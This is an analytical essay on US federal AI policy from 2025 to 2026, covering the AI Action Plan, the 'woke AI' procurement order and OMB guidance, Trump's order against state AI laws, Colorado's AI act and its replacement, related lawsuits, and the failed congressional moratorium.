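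Trump praised start-ups and "small tech" as the source of American strength, and praised the incumbents in the same speech. He said he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia, before he "learned the facts of life". Advisers had told him that the chipmaker had the whole market and that a rival would need at least ten years to catch up, so he dropped the idea. He named OpenAI, Google and Meta, along with "countless startups", as proof that America could not be beaten.

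He also went further than the plan on state laws. He wanted a single federal standard that overrides every state's laws, and acknowledged that someone had warned him this was unpopular. He argued that if fifty states regulate, the strictest one effectively governs the whole country, because companies have to satisfy it. He said he still wanted "good regulation", and that the rules would have to be more brilliant than the technology.

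Sacks's remarks were more measured. On a press call that morning, reported by Fox News (2025), he described the plan's three principles. The plan should benefit American workers, AI systems should be free of ideological bias and "socially engineered agendas", and the government should prevent misuse and theft of the technology while watching for unforeseen risks. In the White House's announcement he added, without giving an example, that the country must avoid "Orwellian" uses of AI. The word could describe a company that slants its chatbot's answers or a government that decides what a chatbot may tell people. The second possibility soon became the main objection to the order Trump signed that afternoon.

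The next day, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from supporters including Amazon, IBM and the American Innovators Network, which represents "Little Tech" companies. Joel Kaplan of Meta welcomed "the right regulatory environment for companies like ours". A White House press release is not a survey of opinion, and large companies can like a policy that also helps small ones. But several massive incumbents were supporting the removal of rules, after Vance had told governments to be suspicious when such a company supports a safety rule.

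### The safety work in the plan

More of the AI Action Plan concerns safety than the speeches would suggest. The plan says the most powerful AI systems, known as frontier models, may pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It calls for government experts to test these models for those dangers in partnership with the companies that build them.

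The AI Action Plan also acknowledges that the inner workings of advanced AI systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), control, and resistance to deliberate attempts to mislead AI systems. AI safety researchers had been asking for this kind of work for years. The plan justifies it as much on military grounds as on safety grounds, since a commander cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

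The AI Action Plan's firmest recommendation, on biology, would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan calls for enforcing this rather than relying on "voluntary attestation". Large suppliers can absorb the cost of screening more easily than small ones, which is the effect that people who make the capture charge warn about, but the administration evidently thought the danger justified it.

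The plan does not require any company to submit a model for testing or to report its own test results, as Biden's order had required of the largest developers. Anthropic had urged the government to do more testing. In the White House's collection of statements about the plan, it still said it was encouraged by the plan's strengthening of safety testing, and asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks".

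At CSIS, Kratsios called the evaluation of such risks "critically important" and said the government was well placed to do it, because national laboratories employ people who understand biological and nuclear weapons. But he accused Biden's officials of being "manically obsessed with existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, and said that under Trump the subject was "not front and center". This is a disagreement about priorities, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that safety is a pretext. An official who thought the risks were invented would have no reason to pay biologists to look for them.

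### From Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for much of this testing. The Biden administration had set it up as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025. He complained that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security, a short version of the ideological-control argument.

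Kratsios gave a similar reason at CSIS, saying that nobody could define safety. Some people meant weapons, he said, and others meant "DEI-related issues" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He described the old institute as an attempt to evaluate "some of these DEI and other" risks. That poorly describes its best-known work. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested the biological, cyber and software capabilities of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

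The new remit keeps that work and emphasises measurement. Kratsios pointed out that testing a model for biological risk still largely meant having a biologist try to get dangerous answers out of it. He wanted NIST to develop repeatable methods that a bank could also use before trusting a model with customer data. The plan also adds tests for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and guidelines for federal agencies that run their own evaluations.

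The plan also gives the centre the political task of studying Chinese frontier models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publishing the results where appropriate. It separately recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so the deletion changes what the government advises companies to consider a risk but doesn't free them from any legal duty. It is the clearest case in the plan of officials editing a safety document for its politics.

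### How the "woke AI" order works

The plan also recommends that the government contract only with developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump's order that day put a narrower version into effect, which covers the models an agency buys and does not bar a developer because of its other products.

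*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the Federal Register text of Order 14319, calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies affecting AI. It says that one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers, a second refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and a third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no company, though the first example matches the Gemini episode. All three examples concern developers' choices rather than government rules.

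Agencies may buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

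The order told OMB to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it), its specifications or its test results. A developer can therefore keep a political judgment in its model if it reveals that judgment to users, an exception the truth-seeking principle doesn't have. The order also told OMB to allow for technical limits, leave vendors room to take different approaches, and make exceptions for national security systems.

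### What vendors have to provide

OMB had 120 days to write the guidance and took about three weeks longer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second. The memorandum does not mention diversity and reads much more like ordinary purchasing guidance than the order does.

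For any new purchase of a language model, an agency has to ask the vendor for four things:

- the policy that sets out acceptable and unacceptable uses of the model
- a summary document on the model, the system or its data, of the kind developers commonly publish, covering matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

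An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it, such as when the public will use the system. It can ask how training affected factual accuracy, what the system prompt contains, which outputs the safety filters block, and how the model scored on tests for political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias, but under the memorandum, each agency decides whether to ask for that information.

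Agencies may also ask about any change a vendor made to comply with a regulation "from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". This covers regulations from the European Union, California and Colorado. The memorandum does not forbid such changes, but it treats state AI laws as a possible source of bias.

Agencies should make the relevant contract requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the system. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* records that the guidance was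 in force when that deadline passed.

OMB exempted national security systems from the rules but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempted AI that contractors happen to use for their own administration and models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still check those models. The open-source exemption fits the plan's support for open models.

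Merve Hickok, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, thought the guidance too weak for its purpose because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny (Hickok, 2026). Developers already publish most of what the minimum requires, so a biased vendor that kept its bias quiet could probably comply. The light requirements also limit the damage that critics on the other side feared.

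### Who decides what is neutral?

Cato had expected Vance's promise of unbiased AI to lead to government rules on content or pressure on companies. The order is a rule, but only for what the government buys. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, a set of short responses, one contributor argued that decisions about content "are not for the government to make", whether it prohibits material or requires it. The contributor found this provision "remarkably heavy-handed" in a plan devoted largely to removing regulation.

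The administration replies in the order itself that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but is obliged not to spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. This is a serious answer, because any employer who buys a research tool may insist that it report history correctly, and a company that dislikes the terms can keep selling to everyone else. Trump blurred the distinction between buying and regulating in his speech when he encouraged all American companies to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in technology, though encouragement alone does not penalize companies that decline.

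The order's definition of DEI raises a harder problem. It includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which anyone who cares about accuracy would oppose, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Suppose a housing official asks a model why mortgage approval rates differ between racial groups. Researchers disagree about the causes, and some think systemic racism is one. A truthful answer would report that view along with the others, as the first principle requires, but a strict reader of the definition could call the answer ideological. The order does not explain how an agency should resolve this conflict.

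In practice, agency officials make the choice, and they answer to the president. OMB's memorandum to them is milder than the order, and for many uses the question will never arise, since neutrality on race has little bearing on a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Where it does arise, a developer that wants federal business and sells one model to everybody has a reason to make the public version acceptable too. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. The order has no expiry date, and a later president could keep its contract terms but change its list of unwelcome ideas.

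## How were the anti-woke and anti-capture arguments joined against state AI laws?

The Action Plan had accepted the states' right to pass "prudent laws", but on 18 November 2025 Trump called on Congress to take AI regulation away from them. In a Truth Social post that day, he complained that "overregulation by the States" threatened an AI boom that was driving the economy, then wrote: "Some States are even trying to embed DEI ideology into AI models". He called the result "Woke AI" and added, "Remember Black George Washington?" He wanted one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". A December White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reprinted the post, including its warning that China would otherwise "easily catch us in the AI race".

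The George Washington picture was Google's mistake, not a state's, as Quartz pointed out. The post included arguments about ideological control and the race with China, but nothing about start-ups or incumbents.

Republican leaders were looking for a bill to which they could attach preemption of state AI laws. According to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025), the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was trying to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. He failed, as had supporters of a moratorium that summer, which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which again referred to start-ups.

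### Four complaints in one order

Trump opened the order with three findings against state AI laws and set them inside a fourth argument, about beating foreign adversaries.

The first finding in Trump's order was that regulation by fifty states makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". That phrase is the only part of the capture charge in the order, which did not accuse any company of seeking a state law to hurt its rivals. Trump kept only Kratsios's point from July about which companies can afford the lawyers, a point the largest companies' own lobbyists have also made. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned at a Washington panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. The association's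 members include Google and Amazon. Yandle's bootleggers supported the rules that closed the bars, whereas this lobby for incumbents argued against differing state rules on behalf of smaller companies.

Trump made the ideological-control argument in the second finding. He wrote that states increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models" and gave one example, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination".

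His third finding was that some states regulate beyond their borders. In July he had said that the strictest state ends up governing everybody. This complaint is about federalism and does not depend on the claims that anyone captured a regulator or slanted a chatbot. It is also in tension with his first finding, because if every company follows the strictest state's rule, each has one rule to follow, not fifty. Both findings can be true on different subjects, since a company can apply California's reporting rules nationwide and still face unusual requirements elsewhere that it cannot combine into one policy. The order does not distinguish between these cases.

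The race with China is the most important argument because it determines how strict a national rule should be. The patchwork complaint supports having a single rule, whether harsh or mild. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and sat on the same panel as Schruers, proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law, which would also end the patchwork. Trump instead asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and only the argument that American companies must be free to move fast supports the "minimally burdensome" part.

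### What Colorado asked of companies

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on AI, in May 2024. It dealt with "high-risk" systems, which it defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, medical care, a place at school or some other necessity. Legislators did not have in mind chatbots that answer questions about subjects such as the founding fathers.

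"Algorithmic discrimination" meant any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait, such as age, disability, race, religion or sex. Differential treatment includes marking women down for being women. A system that does not use sex in its decisions can still have a differential impact if it rejects far more women, for instance because it penalises gaps in employment. American employment law has recognised this second kind of discrimination, known as disparate impact, since the 1970s, and Trump had told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on it wherever they could.

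The law required both developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Developers also had to give their customers the information needed to assess those risks. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, tell people when a system was being used to help make a decision about them, and offer anyone turned down an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce these duties.

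Colorado's act exempted deployers with fewer than fifty employees from the risk programme and the yearly assessment if they had not trained the system on their own data. Small developers had no such exemption. A ten-person company selling software that ranks job applicants had the same basic duty as Microsoft, so the argument about costs to start-ups has force for developers. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's note, reports that many in the industry expected technology companies to avoid Colorado altogether. This resistance is evidence against capture in Stigler's sense, in which the regulated firms want the rule.

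### Does an anti-discrimination rule force false answers?

Trump wrote in December 2025 that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that companies could avoid a "differential treatment or impact". He omitted the word "unlawful", which precedes that phrase in the statute. By April an assistant attorney general had dropped the "may" and described laws that "force AI models to produce false results".

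Suppose a lender accurately predicts each applicant's chance of default and approves everyone below 10 per cent. In one group 60 of every 100 applicants pass, and in another 40 of every 100 do. If the lender fears liability for the gap, it can turn away good borrowers from the first group, accept riskier ones from the second, or adjust the scores. Adjusting the scores is what the administration means by altering a truthful output.

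As courts have usually applied disparate-impact law, though, the gap alone would not make the lender liable. A lender can defend a practice that serves a real business need, but it loses if a less discriminatory method would have served that need as well. Critics can fairly say that a cautious company may reduce the gap before any court requires it, just to be safe.

Defenders of bias rules answer that the predictions are often wrong to begin with. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income clients, disputed the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate, citing more than a decade of research on testing AI systems. Beaudet made a similar argument for the Digital Chamber, a trade group, writing that its members already test for bias and that a face-recognition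 system needs extra tuning to work equally well on black and white faces. That tuning makes the system more accurate.

The two sides are talking about different errors. If a system does badly on a group because it saw few examples of that group, fixing the bias also improves the predictions, and the administration's objection fails. If the groups really do differ in the outcome the system predicts, there is a trade-off, as mathematicians proved in 2016. Unless a score is perfect, it cannot both mean the same thing for each group, so that a score of 10 per cent is a 10 per cent chance for everyone, and wrongly reject good applicants at the same rate in each. Somebody has to choose between these two goals, and neither "accuracy" nor "fairness" settles which to choose.

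Accuracy is even harder to define in hiring. A model trained on a company's past decisions may predict very accurately whom its managers would have picked, but if the managers preferred men, the model is accurate about the wrong thing. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of the federal position, calls this sort of confusion a misunderstanding of how companies build AI systems and of what "accurate" means. The phrase "truthful outputs" covers both questions that have a correct answer, such as whether George Washington was white, and questions that mostly don't, such as who should get an interview.

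The administration's other complaint about the law is stronger because it is based on the statute's text, not on a guess about what a nervous company might do. Colorado exempted the use of a system to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department argued that this excuses some discrimination while punishing the rest. Defenders can reply that widening a pool is different from choosing from it.

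### How the law came apart

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in 2024 with stated reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the legislature could not agree on changes in its regular 2025 session, and in a special session it only postponed the law to 30 June 2026. A working group that included legislators and the offices of the governor and the attorney general then tried to reach an agreement.

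On 9 April 2026 xAI, the AI company of Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world, sued to block Colorado's AI law. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed, among other things, that the law burdened interstate commerce, was vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on equal protection grounds. Its head of civil rights, Harmeet Dhillon, said that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called it the department's first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules. The department's announcement mentioned barriers to innovation only in general terms and did not mention start-ups.

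Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, and the 2024 law never took effect. Ropes & Gray (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from both Washington and the governor, which seems right, but the governor's came first. Polis had asked for a narrower law eight months before Trump returned to office, and the first postponement came months before the December order. Federal pressure did not start the retreat, though it may have settled the terms or the timing.

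The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" the same kinds of decisions. It drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and the yearly impact assessments, but companies still have to tell people about the tools, keep records and respect certain consumer rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Under the old law, a developer could have had to pay the whole cost of a harm that it and a customer were both responsible for. The new law divides liability by fault and holds a developer liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

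EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) described the bill as repealing significant parts of a first-in-the-nation protection, after earlier attempts to amend it had failed. The new version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general must write rules first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay the law, and LawFuel, a legal news site, reported soon after the signing that a court had stayed the attorney general's action.

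Texas reached a similar result sooner. The first draft of its AI law, in December 2024, resembled Colorado's, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The version that took effect in January 2026 forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. A state can therefore avoid the "false results" objection by banning only intentional discrimination, but its law will then miss discrimination that nobody intended.

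### The December order, clause by clause

Trump gave most of the work to agencies and set them deadlines, because a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. He also had nearly every agency consult Sacks, who was still his AI czar.

Trump's order gave the attorney general thirty days to set up a litigation task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the policy of minimal burdens. Trump suggested two grounds: that existing federal regulations override a law, or that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The second argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the order also allows any other legal argument the Justice Department can come up with.

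Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the group on time, in a memo dated 9 January 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). Besides the Colorado case, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest that August supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). In both cases the company had sued first. Minnesota's ban is hard to describe as ideological bias, and in the December fact sheet officials had praised the Take It Down Act, the federal law against such images that Trump signed in 2025.

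The task force's only job was to challenge state laws. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters. Blanche's memo of 13 October concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, but the new task force's duties still include civil litigation and advice on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

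The Commerce Department had ninety days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that might be unconstitutional. States with listed laws would lose only the money left over after construction from a $42 billion federal programme to extend broadband. Agencies also had to consider limiting other grants to states that passed no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce one during the grant. Under the Action Plan, the only test had been whether a state's rules would undermine the grant in question.

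The list, the notice about broadband money and a statement from the Federal Trade Commission were all due on 11 March 2026. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the administration had not completed or announced any of the three. The FTC later issued its statement as a draft. There is no public sign that the Commerce Department has issued its list, which the penalty on broadband money depends on.

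The next clause required the Federal Communications Commission to consider, within ninety days of the list's publication, a national standard for what AI companies report and disclose, which would override conflicting state laws. The list has not been published, so the ninety days have not begun. This clause would have affected AI safety laws more directly than any other, since many of them consist mostly of disclosure duties.

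The FTC's role was to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to propose a statement, and it took comments until the end of the month. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly law-firm digest, the FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as trying to give the best answer possible, and customers reasonably rely on that. In its view, a company that secretly steers its answers towards some other goal therefore misleads customers, whatever its motive and even if a state law requires it. The company can avoid this only by telling users clearly, and a line buried in the terms of service does not count.

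The FTC's example was Colorado's AI Act, although Governor Polis had signed its replacement seven weeks earlier. Arnold & Porter (2026) traced the contrast between accuracy and ideology to the "woke AI" order of July 2025. That order covered only AI that federal agencies buy, while the FTC's proposal would apply much the same idea to every company that sells an AI system.

The proposal's argument for preemption has a gap. The agency argued that a state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law. But if a plain notice to users cures the deception, a company can obey Colorado's law and post the notice, so by the agency's own account there is no conflict. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) notes that the draft contains no formal preemption rule, and one in a policy statement would not bind courts anyway.

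The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected in its comment (EFF, 2026) that the proposal would make the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and give it a tool for informally pressuring companies. The Cato Institute agreed with the administration that state laws raise free speech problems. But Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in Cato's *Public Comment re*, warned that "trading many regulators for one" solves nothing if that one still burdens expression. As far as the public record shows, the proposal had not become final policy by early December 2026.

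**The exemptions.** Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. The draft could not touch state laws on four matters:

- child safety
- data centres and computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms
- a state's own purchase and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

These limits apply only to the proposal for Congress, not to the litigators or the Commerce Department, so a state could still be sued or put on the list over a child-safety law that Congress would leave alone.

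### The March 2026 framework

The White House published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, six days before Sacks left as czar. It asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI and to bar states from regulating how companies develop models, because development crosses state lines. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection. The White House opposed a new federal AI agency and preferred existing regulators, as Kratsios had in July.

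The framework kept the ideological-control argument in a changed form. Its passage on free expression, quoted in Mondaq's *FTC Targets State Efforts To Prevent AI Discrimination In Health*, says AI "should not be used to silence or censor lawful expression or dissent". The framework also called on Congress to stop the federal government from pressing AI companies to change content for ideological reasons. That answers Cato's worry better than anything in the executive orders, but the FTC's draft three months later took the opposite approach.

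EPIC responded the same day with "White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People", which EPIC (2026) cited in its comment to the FTC. The closest thing to a bill in Congress was the Great American AI Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and colleagues from both parties. In August it was still a discussion draft, held up by opposition to preemption. In late September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders to write federal AI safety rules and forbid preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Another proposal, the Frontier AI Act, would override state laws for three years.

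Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the states to move faster than Congress. Congress could still pass a federal law, since some Democrats worked on Obernolte's draft, but the law is unlikely to be minimally burdensome in the sense Trump meant.

### One argument, two kinds of law

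Colorado's was the only state law that Trump named in the order, but the remedies reach every state AI law that conflicts with a policy of minimal burdens, including laws quite different from Colorado's. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sorts their requirements into transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer has to publish how it would stop its model from, say, helping someone build a biological weapon, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois also requires independent audits.

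The complaint about forced bias hardly applies to laws that require developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophe, because such plans don't change what a model tells a student about the founding fathers or rank anybody for a job. The complaint about start-ups is weaker too, since California reserves its fullest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The other two complaints fit these laws better than they fit Colorado's. An AI catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. Rules on the most advanced models are also the most likely to affect a race with China, though publishing a safety plan costs a developer little compared with training a model.

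The two arguments for preemption depended on each other. Anger about "woke AI" gave preemption a popular grievance that a dispute over compliance costs could not, and the start-ups gave it an economic case unrelated to race or sex. Neither argument alone would justify overriding a frontier safety law, and someone who heard only about Colorado's law would not know that frontier safety laws were also at stake.

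The states' choices in 2026 widened the mismatch between their laws and the administration's complaint. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that legislators were backing away from attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, the type of law that best fit the complaint. The types that fit it least were spreading, as legislators pressed on with narrower bills on children's chatbots, AI at work and the prevention of catastrophes.

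One argument in the order does fit safety laws. The order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This argument does not concern incumbents or left-wing ideas, and it could be used against any reporting rule. xAI made a version of it in a December 2025 lawsuit against a California law that requires AI companies to describe the data they train on. The district court refused to block the law while the case went on, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

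## Why did other populists on the right oppose blocking state AI laws?

Trump's December 2025 order came after Congress had twice that year declined to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans, who controlled both houses, helped defeat both attempts. Several of those who opposed the attempts shared Vance's suspicion of the largest technology companies, but they thought the favour those companies wanted from Washington was protection from state laws.

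### The moratorium

Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, traces the idea of blocking state AI laws to the R Street Institute, the free-market group that later praised Vance's Paris speech. Cruz raised it at a Senate hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put it into Trump's budget bill. The provision would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* notes that the definition was broad enough to cover facial recognition and laws on hiring, housing and government benefits. The House passed the bill 215 to 214.

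Unlike ordinary preemption, the moratorium put no federal rule in place of the state laws it blocked. Hung (2026) writes in a law journal that the statute threatened "to erase the space for any local voice". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and then one of the best-known populists in the House, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate unchanged.

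The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money. On 5 June Cruz's committee therefore published a version of the moratorium under which states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in new broadband funds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the budget rules, accepted this version, but opposition kept growing. Inside Privacy reported that state legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, praised the rest of the bill but wrote that this part "threatens to undo all the work states have done" to protect people from misuse of AI, News From The States reported.

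On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic. The deal cut the ban to five years and let states regulate child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and deceptive practices, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", IAPP reported. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would then advance her Kids Online Safety Act. On the night of the deal, the Institute for Law & AI argued in an analysis that the exemptions might not protect the laws she cared about.

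Early on Monday Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, asked Bannon for the first hour of his podcast, *War Room*. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original. The two men and their guests spent the day attacking an "AI amnesty", and Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged Trump's staff to stay out of the fight. Trump was rumoured to be about to back the moratorium publicly at 1 a.m., but he didn't. By then Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4 a.m. on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

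The vote overstates Republican opposition. On Monday morning the compromise seemed to have enough votes to pass. Once Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Susan Collins of Maine had joined the Democrats, it could no longer pass, and the remaining Republicans had no reason to go on record for it. Even Cruz voted to strike the provision he had written. Accounts differ on who changed Blackburn's mind. Bannon and Davis, Nguyen's main sources, take the credit. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her, and the legal analysis had already given her a reason to doubt the deal.

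Cruz blamed the defeat on outsiders, including China, California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom, and "radical left-wing groups" that he said wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He did not mention the Republican governors. He was making the argument that state AI rules are a means of ideological control, but a conservative podcast and a senator from Tennessee had done much to bring about the defeat.

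### The defence bill

The second attempt to block state AI laws came in November 2025, when Republican leaders looked for a way to include the measure in the annual defence bill. Sacks led the late push, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Andreessen called a patchwork of fifty states "a startup killer". Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied within hours that slipping preemption into the defence bill was "an insult to voters" (NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* quotes both men).

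More than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose blocking state AI laws, and members of the armed services committees in both chambers also resisted the idea. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that leaders were looking for another. Trump signed his order nine days later.

### What the opponents argued

Greene objected to the principle of blocking state laws. She wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else", in a post quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). DeSantis said that preemption "takes away our sovereignty". Anyone who holds this view should oppose a federal law that displaces state laws, whether it is strict or lax.

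Blackburn made a narrower case. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate on 1 July, and she listed the bills on privacy and artists' likenesses that it had failed to pass. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, wrote that states had every right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her own children's safety bill. She would accept preemption in exchange for protections, which the moratorium didn't offer. Her position leaves room for a bargain with the White House that Greene's mostly rules out.

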